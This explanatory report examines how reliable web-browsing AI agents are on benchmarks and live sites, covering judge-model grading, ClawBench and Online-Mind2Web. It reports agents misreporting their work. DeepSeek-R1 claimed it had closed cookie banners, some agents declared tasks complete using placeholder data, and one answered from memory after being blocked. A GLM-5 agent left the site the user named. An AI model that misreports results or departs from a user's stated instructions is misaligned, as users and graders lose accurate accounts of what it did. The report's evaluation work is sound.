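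The size of the gap depends on what counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. If an old model always failed a task and a new one solves it in three runs out of five, the new model is more accurate but scores far lower on consistency, which explains some of the lag. The overall score also includes whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, which many users wouldn't care about.

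But the definition can't explain everything, because the project's summary page, *Key Findings*, also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The page suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. It also reports that agents coped well with technical faults, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

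### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models can give inconsistent answers even to a single question, without a long task or a faulty harness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

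The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but passed only 86% of question families on average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed 92.4%. A drop of this size is unsurprising, since even four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time.

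Rojas warns that such error rates could make a model fail most multi-step tasks. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and no mistakes are repaired, the Lisbon task would succeed only 40% of the time. A web agent would probably do better, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and an agent can often catch a mistake in the next screenshot. However, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. An agent that misreads a calendar may therefore misread it again when it checks.

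## What live websites add: pop-ups, blocks, logins and changing pages

The formulas for errors per step assume that an agent fails through its own mistakes. On a live website, an agent can also fail without making any, because the site blocks it, requires a code that only the user has, or sells the room it is trying to book to someone else first. Self-hosted copies of websites mostly leave these conditions out. When AgentHeal simulated access barriers, the average success rate of thirteen models fell by about half.

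### How a live site can end a run

| Condition | In the Lisbon task | How the run can end |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | A notice covers the room rates | Clicks land on the notice until the step budget runs out |
| CAPTCHA | The site asks for proof that the visitor is human | The agent can't continue |
| Bot detection | The site returns "access denied" or an empty page | The agent has nothing to work with, or concludes that Lisbon has no rooms |
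| Login | The site texts a code to the user's phone | The agent doesn't have the code |
| Layout change | The site is trying out a new calendar | A procedure that worked last week no longer does |
| Slow loading | Prices appear some seconds after the rest of the page | The agent reads a half-finished page or runs out of time |
| Changing stock and prices | The 139-euro room goes up to 155 euros before payment | The agent relies on its old notes and breaks the price limit |

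*BrowserArena* (2025) collected tasks from users, ran agents against each other on the open web, and gathered people's feedback on individual steps. Agents repeatedly failed on CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation, where an agent opens a web address instead of following links. Direct navigation fails easily because the agent often has to guess the address, as agents did in Aghzal and colleagues' tests.

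*BrowserArena* found that one model, DeepSeek-R1, consistently misled users about whether it had closed a cookie banner, which should be the easiest of these obstacles because a person can close it with one click. R1 reads only text, where overlays are easy to miss, so it may have been unable to tell whether the banner was gone, but it still reported success. The models also handled all three obstacles differently, so a fix that works for one model may do little for another.

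CAPTCHAs are meant to keep automated visitors out, and they stop many agents. The sensible response is to tell the user, but agents don't always do that. In one of Zhang and colleagues' ClawBench runs, the user wanted to apply for a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto through the property site Zillow, which asked for proof that the visitor was human. The agent, running on GLM-5, recognised the obstacle, eventually went to a different rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped. Switching sites might be reasonable for the Lisbon task, where the user didn't name a hotel site, but this user had specifically named Zillow.

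Live sites also fill in details that the agent never entered. Yang and colleagues show a run in which the user asked for the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent typed "dentist" into a health directory, and the site listed dentists around Quincy, Washington. The agent filtered for five stars and recommended a practice "0.2 miles away". That distance was measured from the centre of the wrong town, and the address in the agent's answer had a different zip code from the one the user gave. A self-hosted copy usually shows every visitor the same page, so an agent can't make this mistake there.

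### Submitting forms on 144 live sites

In most tests on live websites, the agent has to find information. ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, instead uses tasks that change something, such as ordering food, booking appointments, applying for jobs and posting reviews. The agent acts for an invented person, Alex Green, and gets his address, phone number and résumé, a fake credit card, and a new working email address for each run.

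To keep the orders from going through, a person first did each task and marked its final request, the message the browser sends to the site's server when somebody presses "Place order" or "Submit". The agent then works on the real site until it sends that request, which a program watching the outgoing traffic copies and blocks before it reaches the server. In the 153 human runs, the program caught every marked request and blocked no ordinary page traffic.

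The benchmark leaves out tasks that require a phone code or a government ID check, which makes it easier than ordinary use. But it is also harder in one way, because each run starts with an empty browser profile. The agent often has to create an account first, whereas a real user's browser may already be logged in.

For the April results, a judge model compared the agent's whole run with the human one and gave the agent a pass or a fail. All eight models used the OpenClaw harness and had 30 minutes per task.

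| Model | Tasks passed | Failed at the time limit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 17.0% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 5.2% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 48.4% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 10.5% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 2.0% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 35.3% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.9% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 7.2% | $0.11 |

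People took a median of 4.4 minutes per task. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were passed by none of the eight models, and no task was passed by all eight. Sonnet passed either two or three of the 13 travel tasks, as the paper's tables give different counts.

A human check suggests that the judge, itself Sonnet 4.6, did not favour its own runs. People passed 34.6% of Sonnet's runs, slightly more than the judge did, and agreed with 93.5% of the judge's verdicts on them. They also passed slightly more of GPT-5.4's runs than the judge did, and agreed with 85.0% of those verdicts.

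Zhang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that success in controlled tests doesn't carry over to live sites. Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, a version of the self-hosted benchmark, which is twice its ClawBench score. But Sonnet's much higher score with the Hermes harness, described earlier, suggests that a large part of this gap came from OpenClaw rather than the live sites.

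### Why forms are harder than reading

An agent looking for a fact can often find it on several pages, and a wrong click usually wastes only a step. A form can be completed in only one way, and every required field has to be right. Errors add up over fields as they do over steps. An agent that fills in each field correctly 98% of the time and never checks its work gets a 20-field form right only 67% of the time.

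Form fields also depend on one another, and a site may reject an entry that looks fine. On the insurance site Insurify, Qwen 3.5 worked through about 40 screens of questions. The date of birth had three separate boxes, and when filling them directly did nothing, the agent typed the date instead. It was entering details for Alex Green, who lives in Toronto, but Insurify serves the United States. When the site rejected his Canadian postal code, the agent entered a New York one. The judge passed the run, and the paper presents it as a success. The form-filling is impressive, but quotes for a New York address would have been useless to Green.

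A single awkward control can make a run fail. Zhang and colleagues compare three models on setting up a meeting poll with four time options on the scheduling site Doodle. Qwen 3.5 switched the calendar to its month view and entered the dates one after another. GPT-5.4 got stuck on the grid of time slots, tried to operate it with scripts and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash got stuck on the same grid and sent an invalid command in 125 of its 163 turns. In most of those 125 turns, it added the word "Inner" to the end of an element's name.

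To see what stopped the best model, Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per run:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot detection or a CAPTCHA | 8 |
| Stopped just before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details | 2 |

Bot detection and logins account for 13 of the 29 labels. In one of the loops, on Airbnb, the agent performed 1,204 actions before its half hour ran out. Failed runs generally involved many tool calls, with a median of 120 for Sonnet against 64 in its successful runs, so most of these agents weren't giving up too early.

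The seven runs that stopped just before submitting are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to a reluctance to press the button that commits the user, and report a similar pattern in six of the eight models, but their main example doesn't fit this explanation well. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in the basket at the cosmetics shop Soko Glam and was typing the street address when the run ended in the middle of a word, after less than three minutes. The checkout page had just sent a draft of the order, with the address still empty, and that draft matched the pattern for the final request. ClawBench ends a run when its interceptor catches a matching request, so the benchmark probably cut the agent off.

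Another label looks doubtful. On DoorDash, the user wanted a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet put both in the basket, but the run was labeled a wrong-product failure because the reference answer had two 10-piece boxes instead. The run would have failed anyway, since Sonnet never completed the checkout. Two questionable cases don't overturn the results, but they are a reason to treat the counts of causes as rough and "hesitation" as a guess.

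### Two-stage grading and the second task set

Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 of the 1,224 runs, but the interceptor fired in only 111. For at least 104 passes, the judge therefore had only the record of the run, with no captured request to check. Some of these gaps are deliberate. For instance, the judge may pass an agent that did everything up to a phone check, and according to ClawBench's documentation, tasks behind a payment wall have no request that the interceptor can match.

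Newer results come from a two-stage check. First, a program checks whether the agent's final request went to the right URL with the right HTTP method. Then a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks whether the request's contents match what the user asked for. For example, an order for the right dish sent to the wrong street would pass the first stage but fail the second.

The judge can apply either of two rules to unclear cases. Under the lenient rule, a request passes if nothing in it contradicts the instruction. Under the strict rule, anything ambiguous fails. ClawBench's leaderboard from June 2026 shows how much this matters on the second task set, which has 130 tasks on 63 platforms. All of these runs used Hermes:

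| Model | Reached the final request | Passed, lenient | Passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Opus 4.7 reached the final request in 71 tasks. The request contradicted the instruction in 13 of them, clearly matched it in 32, and was unclear in the other 26. Requests often identify a product or time slot only by a code, so some of the unclear ones probably matched. The true rate could be anywhere between the two columns.

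The choice of grading rule also changes leaderboard scores over time. GLM-5.1 scored 18.5% in May, and a month later it scored 34.6% under the lenient rule. It reached the final request 48.5% of the time on both dates, so the higher score almost certainly comes from the change in grading rather than a change in the agent.

Claude Opus 4.6 with Hermes had the best result on the original 153 tasks in June, at 61.4%. Scores on these tasks still come from the older single judge, so they aren't comparable with scores on the second set. The leaderboard also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models would probably score higher on both sets.

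### Training an agent on live sites

If live sites behave differently from copies, one remedy is to train agents on live sites. Yang and colleagues did this in June 2026 with OpenWebRL, which uses a small, 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger one, then trained it by trial and error on about 2,200 tasks.

In each round, the agent attempts a task five times and a judge model marks each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). An attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

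$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}.$$

If two of the five attempts succeed, the successes get about +1.2 and the failures about −0.8. Training then makes every decision in the successful attempts more likely and every decision in the failed ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a group in which all five attempts have the same result, so the researchers discard it. This is useful on live sites because it excludes sites that block every attempt, but it also means that the agent learns mainly from sites that don't block it.

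On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular live sites, the small model's score rose from 32.0% to 47.0% after it was trained to imitate a larger model, then to 67.0% after training by trial and error, with a limit of 30 steps. The larger model scored 63.7%. Given four attempts per task, the small model succeeded at least once on over 90% of tasks. Ai2's MolmoWeb 2, which is larger, has since passed the small model's single-attempt score.

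In a shorter version of the training, removing the messages about the effect of each action lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 65.0% to 57.0%. Han had found that similar notes did not help an agent stuck in a loop. Yang and colleagues' model may have benefited because it had learned from thousands of runs how to use such messages.

Yang and colleagues followed earlier studies in measuring the 67.0% through a paid cloud-browser service that reduces CAPTCHA blocks and dropped sessions. The score therefore leaves out much of the blocking that an agent would meet in an ordinary browser.

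The researchers also read 100 failed runs without that service, taken from several stages of training:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Access and environment: pages that don't load, blocks, CAPTCHAs | 51% |
| Reasoning and knowledge: poor plans, forgotten constraints, missing background knowledge | 27% |
| Grounding and interaction: wrong element, missed control, filter not applied | 13% |
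| Unclear task or wrong verdict by the judge | 9% |

With only 100 runs, the first figure could easily be ten percentage points off, but it is close to the share of site-related labels in Sonnet's ClawBench failures. In most of these runs the agent was following a reasonable plan when the site stopped it, so a better model would help little.

Reasoning errors account for 55% of the failures that weren't caused by access problems, and grounding errors account for 27%. In a typical reasoning failure, the agent was given a shopping task with conditions on price, colour, size and rating, and met all but one. Grounding errors were more likely when the agent sent several actions before looking at the page again. This fits the earlier doubts about whether grounding is the main bottleneck, since even a 4-billion-parameter model failed more often because of constraints and planning than because of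 clicks. The study didn't count larger models' failures, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of them.

For another rough sign of how common blocks are, Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for words such as "CAPTCHA" and "access denied". These words appeared in 14.2% of steps on Online-Mind2Web at the start of training and 23.7% by iteration 80. A keyword search picks up some false matches, and the increase may simply reflect the agent becoming more explicit about obstacles.

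### Why owners block agents, and what they might offer instead

Site owners have good reasons to turn automated visitors away. Yang and colleagues name several in discussing how people could misuse agents like theirs: scraping that breaks a site's terms, fake accounts and engagement, and load on servers that somebody else pays for. ClawBench's agents, for example, sign up under an invented name with a throwaway email address, and some of their tasks are to write reviews. The interceptor keeps the reviews from appearing, but the site's owner can't know that, so the agent looks much like a spammer.

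An agent can also look much like a customer. The Lisbon user wants to pay for a room, and a hotel site that blocks the agent may lose the booking. But even an honest agent is easy to detect. In ClawBench, agents typed 15 to 90 times as fast as people and never moved a mouse, so a site that watches for these signs will catch agents working for shoppers as well as those working for spammers.

This disagreement reached court in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon objected that the agent entered without Amazon's consent and passed for an ordinary visitor. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the customer's rights. The dispute matters for every web agent because it concerns whether the user's permission is enough or the site must also agree.

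Some sites may prefer to offer agents a separate way in. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard developed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let a page offer functions that an agent can call directly. For a hotel site, a call might look something like this:

```
search_rooms(city="Lisbon", check_in="12 May",
             check_out="14 May", refundable=true)
```

The agent would no longer have to find the right calendar cell, and no banner could intercept its click. The site would return a list of rooms or an error message, so fewer failures would go unnoticed. Site owners would also decide which actions to offer.

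But somebody has to write these functions for every site, which is the limitation of APIs that web agents were meant to avoid. A site owner who wants to keep agents out has no reason to write them. The functions also wouldn't help an agent that has lost track of one of the user's conditions before it calls them.

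## How far demonstrations and benchmark scores predict reliability in use

A web agent can score highly on a benchmark and still disappoint the people who use it. Suppose a company tests an agent on 100 tasks and it completes 60. Ten of the failures happened on sites that blocked the agent, so the company drops those tasks, which raises the score to 60 out of 90, or 67%. It then lets the agent retry the 30 tasks it failed, and 10 of the retries succeed, which raises the score to 78%. The model used to grade the results wrongly marks 8 of the remaining 20 failures as successes, so the company reports 87%.

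A customer gets one attempt and can't exclude the sites that block the agent, so their success rate is still 60%, or lower if their tasks are longer than those in the test. These numbers are illustrative, but each effect appears in published results.

### The drop on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, OpenAI and the company Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark by He and colleagues that uses 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tasks were too easy, so they wrote a crude agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without using the site any further. It succeeded on 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

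Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites. About two years after the original Mind2Web came out, they checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. They kept 167 of the old tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They left out sites with strong bot protection, so the benchmark is still easier than the open web. The search-only agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

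Xue and colleagues then ran six agents, starting each task on the given site and telling the agents not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI had released in January 2025, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, had the highest score of the four at 30.7%, and Browser Use scored 30.0%.

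The tasks, graders and rules all differed from those behind the earlier claims, so the drop from 90% doesn't have a single cause, but task length clearly matters. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published scores, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of easy tasks (those a person can do in at most five steps), 49.0% of medium tasks and 32.4% of hard tasks (eleven steps or more). Someone who tried the agent only on easy tasks would have seen it succeed nearly every time. The Lisbon task, at about 30 steps, is well into the hard group.

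More than half of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters and sorting. It often overlooked a price or date range in the instructions or set the wrong one. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and difficult tasks could take up to 44 minutes.

### How far to trust a judge model

Paying people to grade every run is expensive, so Xue and colleagues also built a judge model, WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. It uses the relevant screenshots and the list of the agent's actions to classify the run as a success or failure.

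Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human graders on 85.7% of runs on average, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. The success rates WebJudge gave differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points, because wrongly passed and wrongly rejected runs partly cancel out. For Operator, the published rates imply that WebJudge misjudged about 49 of 300 runs, passing about 20 failures and rejecting about 29 successes. The success rate it gave Operator was therefore only 3 points too low.

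The errors don't always cancel so neatly. If an agent's true success rate is $s$, and the judge passes a share $\alpha$ of the failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of the successes, then

$$\text{reported score} = s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\,\alpha.$$

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared automated judges' verdicts with people's on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge passed 40% of the runs that people considered failures and rejected 12% of the successes. WebVoyager's own judge passed 60% of the failures. At WebJudge's error rates, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would score 54%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 83%, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 29.

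Rosset and colleagues' stricter judge checks each requirement against the screenshots most relevant to it. It wrongly passed only 8% of the failed runs. When they used it to regrade an agent running on GPT-5, the agent's score fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web.

The 48.6% figure is unreliable because the stricter judge also rejected 31% of Fara-7B's successes. Correcting each judge's score for its own error rates gives about 46% from WebJudge and 67% from the stricter judge. These estimates should agree, so the error rates measured on Fara-7B's runs evidently don't apply to GPT-5's. Human verdicts aren't a fixed standard either, since the graders changed 16.6% of theirs after reading the stricter judge's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure.

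Other automatic graders are too strict overall. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) audited the grading of GPT-5.5 runs on 165 tasks on self-hosted sites, where fixed rules determine whether a run passes. In the best setting, 30.9% of runs passed under the rules and 38.2% after human review. Some correct answers had been marked wrong because of their formatting, for example. But Gan and colleagues reviewed only the runs that had failed under the rules, so their correction could only raise the score.

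The choice of judge, which decides whether each run succeeded, can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of agent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on 292 recorded runs, 32% of them successful. The general-purpose language models identified only 35% to 65% of the successes, and given their precision, their verdicts would have produced a success rate of at most 27%. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, identified 88% of the successes but also passed many failures, so its verdicts would have produced a rate of 43%. All the judges worked from text without screenshots, which probably made the job harder. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that could see the screen still passed between 15% and 28% of the failures on phone and desktop tasks.

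Judges are especially likely to pass a failed run if they rely on the agent's own account of it. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) describes a run in which the agent entered the placeholder address bob@example.com and an amount of $9.99, clicked Send and reported that the task was complete. For this reason, OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* tells developers to leave the agent's final message out of WebJudge's input.

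### Does the benchmark still separate agents?

Scores on Online-Mind2Web rose quickly after 2025. These are some of the results that Steel.dev had listed by April 2026, with Operator's two scores from the original study:

| Agent | Graded by people | Graded by WebJudge | Graded by another judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | | | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 93.0% |
| Navigator (Yutori) | 78.7% | 64.7% | |
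| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | |

The choice of grader affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude 4.5 trails Claude 4.0 by 6 points when people grade the runs but leads it by nearly 12 when WebJudge grades them. Yutori, which sells Navigator, reported the results for the two Claude models, Gemini and its own agent.

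The 97% comes from *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* by Müller, who runs Browser Use. His company built its own judge because its agent now writes Python code to collect data, and a judge given only screenshots treats such data as invented. That reason is fair, and Browser Use has published its results and the judge's verdicts. It also kept all 300 tasks, whereas Müller says that many companies remove those they consider impossible. Still, the same company built the agent and the judge, and it improved the agent by having a coding model repeatedly test and revise it. Müller writes that this process used only training data and that he rejected fixes aimed at single tasks, but he does not say whether the training data included any of the 300 tasks.

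GPT-5.4's figure is even harder to check because, according to Müller, OpenAI published neither the judge nor the results for each task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the score more exactly as 92.8%, achieved using screenshots alone. The trackers also sometimes disagree. Müller lists TinyFish's agent at 81% and Steel.dev lists it at 90.0%, and neither explains the difference.

The benchmark therefore no longer separates the best agents well. Scores of 97% and 93% mean about 9 and 21 failures in 300 tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but using a different judge could easily do so, since two judges' scores for Navigator differed by 14 points. Müller attributes his agent's remaining failures to unavailable sites, unclear instructions and changed pages, and calls for harder benchmarks. Newer models may have passed 97%, but there is little room left for improvement. Smaller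 models can still improve substantially; in December, Ai2 reported a score of 75.3% for MolmoWeb 2.

Repeated attempts can also raise a score above 90%. Yang and colleagues' small model passes 90% only with four attempts per task. Extra attempts help a user only if somebody can tell which one worked, and an agent that tries to book a hotel room four times may book four rooms.

### Reaching the right page without the right answer

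Hiding the agent's final message from WebJudge stops false claims from inflating the score, but it also leaves the message's accuracy unchecked. An agent could open the correct hotel page, report the wrong price and still pass.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, tested this directly in July. Their benchmark has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, including specialised sites for finance, industry and public statistics. It has three protocols:

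- Protocol I asks whether the agent can reach the right page with the right filters applied, on 1,000 tasks.
- Protocol II asks the same on 1,000 tasks, 550 of them shared with Protocol I, but gives the agent written instructions for the site.
- Protocol III has 100 further tasks in which the agent must also return one exact answer that people can check.

When people graded the runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 37.1% of the tasks in Protocol I, 45.2% in Protocol II and 21.0% in Protocol III. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28.1%, 36.3% and 16.0%. Because the tasks differ between protocols, Dong and colleagues also graded the Protocol III tasks without requiring the answer. This raised Gemini's score from 21% to 43% and Claude's from 16% to 34%. Even when they reached the right place, both agents gave the right answer only about half the time. They may have misread a chart or taken a figure from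 the wrong row, for example.

For the first two protocols, Dong and colleagues built a judge called NavEval. Besides the actions and the final screenshot, it uses the requests the browser sent to the site, which show the filters that were actually applied. Its verdicts matched people's on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge on the same underlying model. It still scored every agent between 1 and 5 points higher than people did.

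Han reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on Protocol III as of September 2026, at 47%, followed by Kimi K3 at 28%. The leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude's Fable models, so the best agents can probably now score higher than 47%. There is still enough room above that score for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Han's own contest score of 57 came from a different set of tasks and isn't comparable with these results.

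### Answers that go out of date

Live benchmarks can also mark a correct answer wrong. Han compared the 100 public Protocol III tasks with the live sites and found that 13 of the reference answers no longer matched or used a different definition. In one case, the reference and the site measured global warming potential over different periods, 20 years and 100 years. If nobody corrected those answers, a perfect agent could score only 87%. Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network. An agent that can't reach a site may answer from memory, which can be worse than failing. An early version of Han's agent did this after a CAPTCHA blocked it.

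Dong and colleagues plan to replace tasks that stop working. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot of the evidence with every reference answer, which would at least show whether a mismatch came from an agent error or a change to the website.

Many researchers remove the broken tasks, which is reasonable but makes scores hard to compare. *Back to Basics* (2026) drops 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they are outdated or no agent could complete them from the researchers' network. This raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. The judge had passed that agent on 17 of the removed tasks, so either the judge was wrong about some of them or a few of the tasks still worked. Dropping 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks raised the same agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. *Web$hell* (2026) keeps 420 questions after removing those whose source pages have gone or no longer contain the answer.

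### From demonstrations to products

A demonstration is weaker evidence of reliability than a benchmark, because the company chooses the task and can repeat it until it goes well. Viewers learn that the agent can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed reporters a video of someone directing a computer by voice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, called the interaction seamless but staged, and wrote that most people still don't use such agents at work. OpenAI states that the clips in its announcement are edited excerpts, although the times it gives cover the whole run.

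Reports on earlier products in use are less favorable. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* describes the agent mode that ChatGPT had before GPT-5.4 as unreliable and little used. The agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser scored 71% on Online-Mind2Web, so it failed more than one in four tasks even on the benchmark.

Real users also give instructions differently from benchmarks, which usually state everything at the start. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues had ten people carry out open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, by speaking to an experimenter who operated the computer. The sessions produced 1,885 instructions on 66 websites. People looked around before they knew what they wanted, changed their minds after reading reviews, and said things like "select the cheapest one" or "go back and select the one to the right". Later they shortened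 instructions that the experimenter had already learned.

The models that Ye and colleagues tested struggled to interpret such instructions. The participants were students at one American university, the researchers graded the models on recorded pages, and newer models have since replaced those models. OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing the original request. But the study points to a kind of failure that tests with a single fixed instruction can't reveal.

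Products also differ from benchmarks because a user can step in. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI lets developers set their own confirmation policies, so one company's agent may ask before every purchase while another's, on the same model, asks less often. Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the work while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but holds back on "consequential decisions". OpenAI's announcement doesn't list these decisions, though paying for a hotel room would presumably be one.

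Astra also has safety checks that can pause a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI designed these checks to catch misuse and unauthorised actions, so they wouldn't detect that the agent had picked the wrong room. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

How much a confirmation helps depends on what it contains. If the Lisbon agent asks, "Reserve a double at Hotel Alfama for 119 euros a night?", the user will probably agree, because the hotel and the price look right. If it adds "non-refundable", the user can notice the mistake and stop the booking. A confirmation that only repeats the agent's summary will also contain any errors in that summary.

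OpenAI reports one measure of harmful behaviour. In a test on computer tasks, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. With Auto-review, an automatic check that can refuse an action, the rates fell to 1.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI chose the tasks because they tend to provoke mistakes, so these rates aren't estimates of how often the agents do harm in ordinary use.

When OpenAI announced Astra, it did not report how often the agent succeeds at customers' web tasks, how often it hands a task back, or how often users catch a mistake when asked to confirm. Without these figures, customers can't tell, even from benchmark scores, whether Astra would get 90% or 99% of bookings right.

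### Time and price per task

Two agents with similar success rates can cost very different amounts to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models from 2025 on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. SeeAct with GPT-5 completed 42.3% for $171, or 57 cents per task. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% for $1,577, or $5.26 per task. The cost per completed task was about $1.35 for the first agent and about $13 for the second.

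Han's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $170 to $230 per 100 tasks, or roughly $3 to $4 per correct answer at the final score of 57. Nearly all the cost came from input, because the harness resent the five latest screenshots at every step. An average step used 10,600 input tokens and 127 output tokens. If Astra used as many tokens per step, a 30-step run like the Lisbon task would cost about $3.40 at its September price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Han estimates that using the model's native interface and caching repeated input would cut the cost by 55% to 70%.

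Grading an agent's runs can cost more than producing them. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists human grading of a full set of 300 Online-Mind2Web runs at $3,500, or nearly $12 per run. This price helps explain why most developers use a judge model instead.

Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score. OpenAI reports that Astra, with an updated Codex harness, finishes Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did, but gives no success rate for that test. A 40-minute wait is bearable if the user can do something else meanwhile, but that is harder if the agent keeps stopping to ask questions.

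### When an imperfect agent is worth using

Web agents have improved, even by strict measures. On WebRetriever's hardest protocol, where people verify the results, Anthropic's agents rose from 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47% with Claude Opus 4.8. An agent also doesn't need to be close to perfect if somebody checks its work.

Suppose a task takes $H$ minutes by hand and checking the agent's result takes $c$ minutes. The agent is right with probability $p$, and when it is wrong, the user does the task by hand. On average, the user saves

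$$pH - c$$

minutes, so the agent is worth using when $p$ is greater than $c/H$. If finding and booking a room takes 20 minutes and checking the booking takes 3, even an agent that succeeds 15% of the time breaks even. One that succeeds 60% of the time saves 9 minutes per booking, and one that succeeds 90% of the time saves 15.

This assumes that the user notices every mistake and can undo it. At 20 euros an hour, saving 15 minutes is worth 5 euros, before subtracting the cost of the run. If one booking in fifty turns out to be non-refundable and the user finds out only when cancelling, the user loses two nights at 119 euros each. That averages 4.76 euros per booking, almost the whole gain. A supervised agent's value can therefore depend more on how many of its mistakes go unnoticed than on its success rate.

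Some tasks also take nearly as long to check as to do. A user can check a booking against six conditions in a few minutes, but they would have to search the hotel site again to confirm that the agent found the cheapest suitable room in Lisbon.
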